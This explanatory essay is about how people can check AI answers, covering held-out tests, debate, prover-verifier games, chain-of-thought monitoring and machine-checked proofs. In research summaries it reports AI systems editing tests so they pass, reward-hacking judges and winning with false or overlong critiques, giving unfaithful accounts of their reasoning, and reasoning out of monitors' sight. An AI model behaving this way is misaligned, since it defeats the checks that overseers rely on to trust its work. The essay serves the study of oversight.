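The tests are direct evidence of what the two drugs do to liver cells, and nobody had to follow the AI's reasoning to run them. They are much weaker evidence that the AI chooses drugs better than Peltz does. If two of the five drugs were going to work, and the AI and Peltz had picked equally well, chance would put both working drugs among the AI's three picks 30% of the time. The company also chose which case to publicise. A drug that works in a dish may do nothing for patients, or harm them.

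People can also test a system on held-out cases, questions whose answers they know but have kept from the system. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. Before they published the answer, he described the problem to Google's Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned five possible explanations and ranked his team's first. Surprised, Penadés emailed Google to ask whether it had seen his files, and it had not.

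One success is weak evidence of how often a system is right. A system that is wrong in 3% of cases has about a 5% chance of getting 100 in a row right. To rule out an error rate of 0.1% with the same confidence, a hospital would need about 3,000 cases without a mistake. The held-out cases must also resemble later ones. A system that reads adults' scans well may do badly with children's, and if it fails on different kinds of cases than a doctor would, the doctor may not think to test for them.

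The solver must not control the test. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that when programmers set up a training environment slightly wrong, AI systems often edit the tests to always pass instead of solving the problem.

Experiments are hard to speed up. Google DeepMind points out that even in an automated laboratory, cells need time to grow and reactions need time to finish, and that such laboratories suit only some fields. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists and found that 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, while about 25% said theirs had shrunk. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. Hall cautions that the researchers recruited scientists through online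 panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI.

Checking also takes up some of the time AI saves. Of the scientists who save time with it, 89% spend more than a tenth of the time saved checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. They asked it to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. The messages can't show how often scientists checked answers in other ways.

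A laboratory with 1,000 hypotheses and time to test 20 has to choose which 20. If very few of the hypotheses are right, even a careful expert's choices may be mostly wrong. Checks that are quicker than an experiment help people decide what to test first, so they are useful even when an experiment will eventually settle the question.

### Judging an answer in parts

Someone who can't assess a 100-page transport plan may still be able to check a single fare or cost estimate. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when a series of small checks gives a person good reason to accept an AI system's claim. In their example, an AI system tells a conference organiser that a schedule has no conflicts. The organiser picks one of the schedule's requirements at random, such as a speaker's available hours, and compares it with the records. If the schedule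 has *J* requirements and breaks at least one, this check has at least a 1/*J* chance of exposing the problem, however persuasive the AI is.

How much sampling helps depends on how many requirements the schedule breaks. If it breaks 40 out of 200, ten random checks will find at least one conflict about 90% of the time. If it breaks only one, ten checks will find it 5% of the time, even if that conflict makes the schedule unusable. The organiser would need 190 checks to be 95% sure of finding it.

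People also make mistakes when they check. Zhang and colleagues show that each extra check makes a false claim less likely to get through but gives a true claim another chance to fail. Suppose a sound answer has 20 parts and a reviewer approves each part 95% of the time. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent, the whole answer passes only about 36% of the time. Reviewers could accept an answer despite one or two objections, but then they might miss a real error.

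Splitting an answer into parts can still be worthwhile, since people judge small parts more reliably than large ones. In Zhang and colleagues' model, splitting helps if each part is easier to check by enough to offset the larger number of checks.

Some errors arise only when the parts of a solution are combined. Suppose the transport plan's passenger forecast assumes a fare of €2, while its budget assumes €3. An economist might find the forecast reasonable and an accountant might approve the budget, but the budget includes €3 fares from passengers who would only have paid €2. Somebody has to judge whether the parts fit together, and that may be nearly as hard as judging the whole plan.

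In 2020, William Saunders and colleagues tried an extreme version of this method, in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. Zhang and colleagues report that this exposed some invalid arguments, but that judges disagreed widely about individual steps and the combined verdict was unreliable.

A random check also wastes most of the reviewer's effort on parts that are fine. A critic who had read the whole plan could go straight to the fares.

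### Debate before a weaker judge

Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed in 2018 that a second AI system should argue that the first one's answer is wrong. After several turns of debate, a person or a weaker AI system decides which is right. If developers use the debates for training, they reward the winner.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work for a large change to a computer program. The critic claims that one function gives the wrong result for a certain input. The author goes through the function step by step to show that it doesn't. The critic disputes one step, which relies on a library of existing code, and the author cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the documentation is for a different version of the library than the one the program uses. The judge now only has to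 look up which version the program uses.

The idea comes from interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. For example, a colour-blind person has two balls that look identical to them, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the friend whether they were swapped. The friend can always tell if the colours differ, but otherwise has to guess, and would be right ten times in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts. After ten correct answers in a row, the colour-blind person can therefore be almost certain that the colours differ, even though they can't see the difference.

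In a debate, two provers argue for opposite verdicts. Suppose the question is whether White can force a win within 40 moves from some chess position. A full proof would have to cover every possible reply by Black, which is far too much to read. But if two perfect players play the game out, the judge only has to see whether White wins within 40 moves. If White can force a win in that time, White's player will win, and if not, Black's player will prevent it.

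Irving and his colleagues proved that a judge who can do only short checks could settle any question in the class PSPACE by judging a debate. PSPACE contains every question in NP and probably many that have no short certificate, such as whether a player can force a win in certain games. The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Real debaters don't meet these conditions, so experiments are needed to learn whether debate helps people find the truth.

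### What the experiments found

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the first results on debate, which were mixed. In 2022, short debates about a text did not make judges more accurate. In 2023 and 2024, debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. But when judges had all the information, they did not consistently do better with a debate than by answering directly. Some of the benefit in the hidden-text experiments probably came from the quotations, which wouldn't help a judge who has the whole argument but can't tell whether it is sound.

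Carro and colleagues ran new experiments without a hidden text. They chose ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life, and wrote pairs of statements about them, one true and one false. Judges picked the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement in half of the sessions and for the false one in the rest.

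| Judge | What the judge saw | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| People | One adviser | 51% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85% | 79% |

Debate helped people, but a single adviser didn't. However, the people who saw debates started from a lower level, so they had more room to improve. Guessing would have been right half the time, and a judge who is right 58% of the time is not a safe basis for approving a medical treatment. Results for AI judges varied by model, and the fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance.

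Groups of human judges did better, and weighted voting raised their accuracy from 46% to 65%. Discussion was riskier because, in panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer gave in more often than a minority with the wrong one. In diverse panels, the minority gave in more often when it was wrong.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested weaker AI judges on programming problems and grid puzzles. The judge saw the whole problem and a proposed answer. It heard either only from the model that had proposed it or also from a critic, which was free to agree with the answer. The judge's score combined how well it recognised right answers and wrong ones. Adding the critic raised that score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings, mostly because the judge rejected more wrong answers, and made no clear difference in the other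 two.

The critic helped only where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where the judge tested the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. If a critic says "this program fails when the list is empty", the judge can test that claim even if the program as a whole has no certificate.

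Elasky and colleagues also found that a single critique worked about as well as a longer exchange. A group could therefore start with one independent critic and a judge who checks each objection, which takes much less work than a full debate.

### When the judge becomes the target

A judge who does well in a single debate may do worse once a model has trained on thousands of the judge's verdicts. The model may learn which mistakes the judge tends to miss and make more of them, a problem known as reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) measured this on competition-style mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. They knew the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

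When the judge saw only the solutions, it kept giving higher marks while the solutions became less accurate. When a critic also argued against each solution, accuracy peaked slightly higher and stayed near that peak for much longer.

| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the true answers. Staying near the peak may matter more than the two extra points, because developers can't measure accuracy on a problem with no known answers, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

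The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long critiques. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing more and more. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but they admit that may be too short to explain a subtle flaw. They think that without such limits, debate training will probably end with the debaters fooling the judge. They also describe a similar study by Wells and colleagues, in which solutions became more accurate but critics learned to win with false objections.

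### Arguments too tangled to judge

Debate also assumes that a critic who knows an answer is wrong can show where the error is. That assumption often failed in the experiments Barnes and Christiano describe in *Debate update* (2020), in which people debated physics questions before human judges. A debater with the wrong answer could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. The opponent knew the conclusion was false but could say only that each step had a small chance of being wrong.

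Barnes and Christiano give a simplified example with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A standard test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below some value *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without doing much of the work of factoring the number.

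To a judge, a debate in which a long argument contains a hidden error looks much like one in which the argument is right and the critic is merely being difficult. If one of an argument's 1,000 steps is wrong, checking 20 at random finds the error only 2% of the time. But long arguments that are right also look doubtful. If a judge is 99% sure of each of 100 steps, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all the steps are right is only about 37%.

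This problem may be worse when the solver's reasoning is unfamiliar. Barnes and Christiano observe that an expert's reason for believing something can have a very different structure from any argument a layperson could follow. An AI system might recognise the right answer from patterns in millions of examples, then have to build a separate, much longer argument for the judge. The skill that produced the answer might not help the system or its critic find a mistake in that argument.

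Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a partial solution that changes what the critic has to do. The first debater, the prover, splits its claim into smaller ones. The second, the estimator, only gives the probability that each is true. The prover then has to pick one probability to dispute and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. If neither debater can find the flaw in a tangled argument, the estimator can still win by giving many of the claims low probabilities, because the prover can't show that any particular probability is unreasonable.

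In prover-estimator debate, an honest estimator can provably defeat a dishonest prover on average without needing much more computing power. But the method rejects some true arguments. A sound argument is sure to win only if it is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't overturn the conclusion. A case for a new bridge that rests on several independent surveys might be stable, while one that needs 50 uncertain estimates all to be right would not be. The result is about idealised debaters and doesn't show how trained models would behave. The July 2026 version of the paper also corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

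### Solutions written for a weaker checker

People can also train a model to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this with school mathematics problems, using a prover-verifier game. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, was rewarded in one role for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in another for wrong solutions that it accepted. The verifier then learned from both kinds of solution, and the cycle repeated.

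According to Zhang and colleagues, this training also made solutions easier for people to check when they had little time. But a model trained only to get the right answer solved more problems, though its solutions were harder to follow. This trade-off is a particular problem for anyone who wants an unfamiliar solver. If a correct solution gets no reward when the verifier can't follow it, training discourages methods that are unfamiliar to the verifier, and these may be the ones that the group lacks.

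The game also doesn't guarantee that a readable solution is right. Elasky and colleagues note that it aims at legible reasoning, not true conclusions.

In some later work, a verifier questions the model about each answer while the model is in use. In 2025 Amit and colleagues developed models that must convince a fixed verification program. The program rejects any false proof with high probability, but the method works only on problems for which someone can write such a program. Zhang and colleagues tried a looser version in which one language model challenged another's answers to two sets of very difficult questions. Answers that the challenger accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. When the researchers told the first model to defend a wrong answer, the challenger usually rejected it.

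### Asking another AI system

AI checkers are fast, and they can help a system improve its own work. Google DeepMind's Aletheia pairs a model that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language with one that reads them and reports any flaws it finds. In February 2026, Aletheia solved six of the ten unpublished research problems in a competition called First Proof, the best result of any entrant. That result doesn't measure what share of wrong proofs the checker would catch.

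An AI checker is least useful where it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks, and models from different companies often share mistakes. If two models are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second will approve 60% of the first one's mistakes because it makes them too. If their errors were independent, it would approve only 20%.

AI judges also have biases. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that they favour answers because of position or length, or because the judges wrote the answers themselves. A model trying to win approval could learn to exploit any of these biases.

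These weaknesses matter less when people ask an AI system for objections instead of a verdict. Elasky and colleagues report that critiques written by models have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the models sometimes invent problems. An invented objection wastes the reviewer's time, but the reviewer can check it and reject it. If an AI judge wrongly approves an answer, people may not check that answer again.

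Before relying on an AI checker, people can test it on answers they already know are right or wrong. The test should include real mistakes from the system it will review, because a checker may catch every planted error and still miss errors it would have made itself.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it for signs of trouble. If the text contains a valid proof, the theorem is true even if the model found it another way. But if a doctor wants to know whether the model took a patient's kidney disease into account, the text helps only if it reflects what the model actually did. A model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried the 1 in an addition but had used a different method.

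Written reasoning is also becoming less informative because models can do more without it. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than they expected. In one of the institute's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any steps. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that the hardest problems it solved would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the hardest would take about 6 minutes.

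Models will probably keep getting harder to monitor through what they write. In an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models get better at reasoning without written steps as their basic training makes them better at predicting text. The researchers call their measures imperfect, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor this way.

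People can still ask a model to write an argument for its answer, then check that argument as they would check a person's. But for most problems, the best check doesn't depend on the model's account of itself.

| Problem | Best check available | What it leaves unverified |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | A proof assistant | Whether the formal statement is the one people meant |
| Computer program | Tests, and a critic who looks for inputs that break it | What happens with inputs that nobody tried |
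| New use for a drug | Tests on cells, then a clinical trial | Rare or late harms, and effects on patients unlike those in the trial |
| Medical diagnosis | The system's record on held-out cases, then the patient's progress | Rare diseases, and recoveries that would have happened anyway |
| Scientific theory | Predictions about data that nobody has collected yet | Whether a different theory would predict the same data |
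| Long factual report | Random checks of its claims against the sources | A single serious error, omissions, and conflicts between parts |
| City transport plan | A trial on a few routes, and debate about the rest | Long-term effects, and whether the city chose the right goals |
| Decision that can't be tested in advance | Independent critics, and a judge who checks their objections | Errors that no critic found |

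## Is a checked answer that nobody understands still a gain?

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They had reduced the problem to 1,834 maps, which a supercomputer took more than a month to check. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) reports that people still have no proof they could check without a computer. Philosophers have disagreed since 1976 about what people know when a machine has done the checking.

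### Is running a program an experiment?

Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer proof of the four-color theorem had brought an empirical element into mathematics. Anyone who accepts the theorem relies on the claim that carefully written programs usually give true results. Pure reasoning can't establish that claim, just as it can't establish that a thermometer works. He thought people do know the theorem, but partly in the way they know a laboratory result.

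Tyler Burge replied in 1998 by comparing the computer with memory. A mathematician who remembers proving a lemma this morning is entitled to use it without first testing their memory, unless they have reason to think they misremember. Burge thought people were similarly entitled to accept another person's intelligible statement or a computer's printout. On this view, the computer's reliability is not part of the proof, just as the mathematician's memory is not.

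Burge's reply works best when nobody has a reason for doubt. By 2026 users of proof assistants had one, because people had found bugs in the programs that check proofs. For the Riemann hypothesis, they responded by compiling the code on many machines and running several independent checkers, which looks a lot like repeating an experiment. But proofs on paper need similar care. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and Percy Heawood found a mistake in it 11 years later. Someone deciding whether to rely on a theorem needs to know how likely an error is, whether or not philosophers call the knowledge empirical.

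### An opaque solver and a transparent checker

Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science who studied computer simulations, introduced the term "epistemic opacity" to describe processes whose relevant steps a person cannot inspect or follow. Appel and Haken's program was opaque only in a limited sense. It ran too fast for anyone to follow, but they knew its rules and could in principle have said at any moment what it was doing, such as looking for a colouring of map 734. Duede and Davey think Burge's reply depends on this kind of transparency.

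A trained neural network is harder to follow. Its developers know how they trained it and can print out every number inside it, but they usually can't state the rule it uses to turn a question into an answer. Researchers have recovered parts of such rules, such as those Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59, but a research-level proof involves far more than addition.

Burge imagined a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. If the genius has always been right, people have good grounds to expect the next claim to be right, but Burge thought this was a different kind of support from a proof. Duede and Davey see language models in the same position. They propose checking the model's proof with a proof assistant, since people know the rules the assistant follows. People then know the theorem through the checker, however the model found the proof.

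Software can check a proof that people can't fully check themselves, as it did for the proof of the Kepler conjecture. This doesn't help when a model states a result without a proof, or when the question isn't mathematical. People then have only the model's track record to go on.

### How far does a good record stretch?

People often rely on results they can't check. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), John Hardwig described a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how the team arrived at the number it reported. He concluded that scientists can have good reasons to believe a result without having the evidence themselves, because they have good reasons to believe that their colleagues have it.

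A large physics team is only partly comparable to an AI system. In the team, somebody understands each part of the work, can answer questions about it and has a reputation to lose. An AI system working alone may produce a result that no person understands any part of.

Reliabilists, such as the philosopher Alvin Goldman, hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if nobody understands how the process works. On this view, a driver can trust a fuel gauge without knowing how it works, and people could trust an AI system that is nearly always right. But a system that is nearly always right on one kind of question may be less reliable on another.

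Duede and Davey imagine a neural network that learns to tell which graphs need no more than four colours. A graph here is a set of dots joined by lines, and any map becomes one if we draw a dot for each country and a line between neighbours. The network has never made a mistake, and it classifies all 1,834 of Appel and Haken's graphs as needing at most four colours. Duede and Davey count this as strong evidence, but not as mathematical knowledge.

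The network's approval could be much weaker evidence than it looks. Graphs that come from flat maps can be drawn without crossing lines, and nobody has found one that needs five colours. Every "no" example in the network's training must therefore have been a graph that can't be drawn without crossing lines. The network might have learned to approve every graph that can be drawn that way, and to look for colourings only in the others. It would then have a perfect record and approve all 1,834 maps without testing any of them.

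A system's track record on familiar problems supports its answer to an unfamiliar one only if the system works in much the same way on both. People can make the record more informative by collecting the system's answers to open questions and later checking a random sample, however much work that takes. Suppose instead that the system answers 200 open questions and people check only the 50 they can settle, finding 49 of the answers correct. The system is right on 98% of those, but it may be wrong about many more of the other 150, which are probably harder.

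### Reasons that colleagues can use

A system can give reasons for an answer even if nobody can follow how it found the answer. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo argue that science needs only the reasons. They say explanations serve the community by letting colleagues assess a claim, find where they disagree and build on it. An explanation doesn't have to report how anybody reached the conclusion, and human scientists can't reliably observe their own reasoning anyway. For example, a mathematician may guess a theorem from a drawing and then publish an algebraic proof, which is no worse for leaving out the drawing.

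The objection is that a persuasive rationale can be wrong. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then often chose A on new questions where it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that didn't mention the pattern. Readers may not notice such errors, just as the AI judge in the theory-building study favoured elaborate theories even though they predicted no better.

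How much this matters depends on whether colleagues can test the reasons. If a model recommends a drug because it blocks a certain enzyme, a laboratory can test whether it does. If people can only judge how convincing the reasons sound, they will also support a fluent model's wrong answers. Singer and Garzino Demo expect AI agents with different training to expose one another's hidden assumptions, which should help if the agents don't all share the same assumptions.

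Sometimes people do need to know how a decision was made. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan applicant because of their postcode, but the explanation it generates cites low income. Even if low income might be a good reason to refuse a loan, the applicant or a court would want to know the actual reason for the refusal.

### The declaration and the replies

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on September 11, 2026. The signatories, who include Tao, accept that AI can solve major problems in many fields, but they object to AI companies using these problems as a benchmark. They see solving problems as a means to the real goal, which is understanding.

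The medallists say that in the past, the solution to a famous problem nearly always contained new ideas, which other mathematicians discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. They fear that nobody will do this work if AI companies rush out large numbers of "true/false" results. They also warn that hurried announcements often fail to credit earlier research.

A day later, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) gave a philosophical argument for a similar view in *After Math*. They distinguish logical proofs, which a machine can check step by step, from intelligible proofs, which give people ideas they can grasp, pass on and use elsewhere. The two used to go together, because nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without first understanding why the theorem was true. Now that AI can produce a logical proof without an intelligible one, they call a certified result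 an answer, and think it becomes a solution only when people can understand it.

They add that an intelligible argument without a complete proof is at least as serious a problem. On the day of the Riemann announcement, for example, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. According to Torres, several readers took about eight hours to report problems they had found with the help of AI models.

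Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, defended machine proofs in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. Nguyen concludes that verified machine proofs add to what mathematicians can do. But his comparison has the same weakness as Hardwig's, because each part of the classification was understood by someone.

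Some mathematicians also reject the ranking of goals. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, describes a spectrum. At one end are people whose goal is to solve problems and who value understanding as a means, and at the other are people whose goal is to understand and who value problems as a means. He doesn't want to tell either group its attitude is wrong. For Hales, what matters is that mathematics is consistent and reliable enough for science and civilisation to depend on.

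### Using an answer before anyone understands it

The best support for Nguyen's side comes from earlier results that depended on an unproved hypothesis. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast way to test whether a number is prime, but it was certain to be right only if a generalised version of the Riemann hypothesis was true. A later form of the test checks a 300-digit number by repeating a short calculation fewer than a million times. The 2026 proof covers the version of the hypothesis that the test needs, so the test is now certain to be right. Nobody had to understand the proof to get this gain, though the gain is small in practice because a slower test that doesn't need the hypothesis has existed since 2002.

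People can also use an answer to decide where to stop looking. Many computer programs multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers. Doubling the width and height of the tables multiplies the work by 8 with the usual method. Volker Strassen reduced this to 7 in the late 1960s, and many researchers were confident that better methods could bring it as close to 4 as anyone liked. Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI proved in autumn 2026 that the limit is about 4.76 for very large tables. Researchers can now stop trying to reach 4.5, even if they haven't read the proof.

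Medicine has long used treatments before knowing why they work. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane did not explain its main mechanism until 1971. Hector Zenil of King's College London expects AI to produce much more of this. King's College London's *AI could soon run science itself, researchers suggest* (2026) describes a possible "alien science" of results that work but that people struggle to understand. Zenil says people may have to choose between limiting discovery to what humans can understand and letting machines go further.

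### A proof that experts have digested

The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture gave people an answer, and an explanation followed soon afterwards. In 2009, the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proved that if a certain conjecture about polynomials is true, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question about random data by reading exponentially less of it than an ordinary computer would need to.

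PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives a small example of such a polynomial. Suppose the data consist of four bits, each 0 or 1, and the quantum computer says yes with probability

0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃.

Changing *x*₄ shifts this probability by 0.5, while changing any other bit shifts it by at most 0.2. An ordinary computer can therefore read *x*₄ first. If it is 1, the probability is between 0.6 and 0.9 whatever the other bits are. The computer then keeps reading the most influential remaining bit until it can predict the probability closely enough.

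This could fail if each of a million bits had only a minute influence. Under the conjecture, at least one bit has a sizeable influence as long as the probability still varies a good deal, and the minimum size of that influence doesn't depend on the number of bits.

The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) found the proof in autumn 2026 with a research system that ran a non-public Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day, and Lean accepted it. The conclusion about quantum computers followed immediately from the 2009 result. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he had not yet understood the proof of his own conjecture. He believed it because of the Lean certificate and because other experts had gone through and understood it.

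Four of those experts, Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, had already written an exposition. They were unusually well prepared because they had proved a special case of the result in August. The AI's proof also built on ideas that people had published, although the four found that it brought everything together in "a rather magical way".

Other proofs have been harder to digest. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, November 20, 2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how far people had got in digesting them. The first, on the Euler equations of fluid flow, had a proof that people could read. The second, on the Navier-Stokes equations, had a paper whose general strategy was clear, but the paper still needed to be written properly. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis came last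 because it existed only as Lean code.

The Unique Games Conjecture may be a better example of unfamiliar reasoning. It implies that for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the approximations given by the best known methods is as hard as solving the hardest problems in NP. OpenAI released a proof in October. On his blog *Shtetl-Optimized* (2026), Aaronson quotes the first impressions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years. The central construction was new to her, and she called it "some alien craziness". She found the paper impossible to read without AI help. But when she asked OpenAI's model Astra what one key component was supposed to do, it put together an answer from claims scattered across the paper.

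These cases suggest that experts can understand a machine proof quickly when it is close to ideas they already know. If so, the proofs that add most to what people know may take the longest to understand. Moshkovitz thought people had a lot to learn "from the aliens", and her experience suggests that AI can also help people understand such proofs sooner.

### What people can do once they understand

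Once people know a theorem is true, they can use whatever follows from its statement, but understanding the proof also lets them try its method on other problems. A certificate for the result on primitive sets, for example, would show only that the conjectured bound holds. Someone who understands the proof's chains of random divisions can also ask whether a different rule for choosing the divisors would settle a different question.

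AI systems can also develop a method further. After the first proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, PSI had its system work on related problems, and the system improved the original result twice along the way. So one result can now lead to another without people understanding the first. But people who don't understand the results have less basis for deciding which problems the system should try next.

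Understanding can also reveal that a system is pursuing the wrong goal. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One model, written as readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers the risk, as Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. The pattern was real, because hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they survived more often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have sent home people who needed intensive care.

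A test on held-out records would not have caught this, because those records contained the same pattern. People noticed it because they could read the rule and knew that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia. A neural network trained on the same records was more accurate, but it might have learned the same pattern without anyone being able to notice.

People can misuse a correct theorem in a similar way. After the Aaronson-Ambainis proof, a computer scientist told his 137,000 followers on X that the dream of quantum supremacy, meaning quantum computers that far outperform ordinary ones, was dead. Aaronson replied that the theorem rules out only one kind of advantage, which most experts had not expected to exist. For example, it doesn't affect the quantum algorithm for factoring numbers, because that algorithm relies on a repeating pattern, not random data. Correcting this mistake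 required understanding the theorem, but not the AI's proof of it.

People learn from trying to understand a problem even when they fail. At about 11, Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by looking at the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, and these by 6 and 6. He found that the differences always become constant if one takes them often enough, for fourth and higher powers as well. This didn't prove the theorem, but it helped him understand polynomials much better when he later studied them at school. A pupil who gets the answer from an AI system straight away may never make that kind of discovery.

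### Learning from a stronger player

Board games offer some evidence of what people can learn from a machine that thinks differently. DeepMind's program AlphaZero taught itself chess without studying human games and became far better than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract ideas from it that chess players didn't have. They searched the program's internal numbers for patterns that explained its choice of plan. They kept the patterns that contained something absent from human games and that they could teach to another AI system.

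Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on three or four of these ideas, saw AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
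| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, then brought it back. The weakness would later make it worth giving up the queen. The grandmaster, who called this "clever", had missed AlphaZero's plan in all four of the first puzzles based on that idea but found it in two of the four new ones.

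Together the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. That is encouraging, but the fourth player improved by only one puzzle, and no comparison group practised without AlphaZero's analysis. The new puzzles may also have been easier. And because Schut and colleagues kept only ideas that another AI system could learn, the study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The players didn't learn every idea they were shown. One had trouble with AlphaZero's tendency to gain space instead of winning back a pawn, and several mentioned its move in their notes but then chose a more familiar one.

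In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, with some moves that astonished the commentators. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a superhuman program to estimate the quality of more than 5.8 million moves made by professional players from 1950 to 2021. The players' moves improved after such programs appeared. They also made more moves that had not occurred before in the recorded games, and these new moves became associated with better play.

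Players may have memorised some of these moves from the programs without understanding them. The moves were also judged by a program, which may have favoured moves in the style of other programs. Even so, the results are evidence against the worry that people stop thinking for themselves once a machine is better than they are.

Professional players have an obvious reason to study a stronger program: it helps them win. Mathematicians have less reason to spend a year explaining a theorem that a machine has already proved, because universities and journals mostly reward new results. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, suggests giving academic credit for a "motivated explanation", comparable to what people used to get for proving an open problem.
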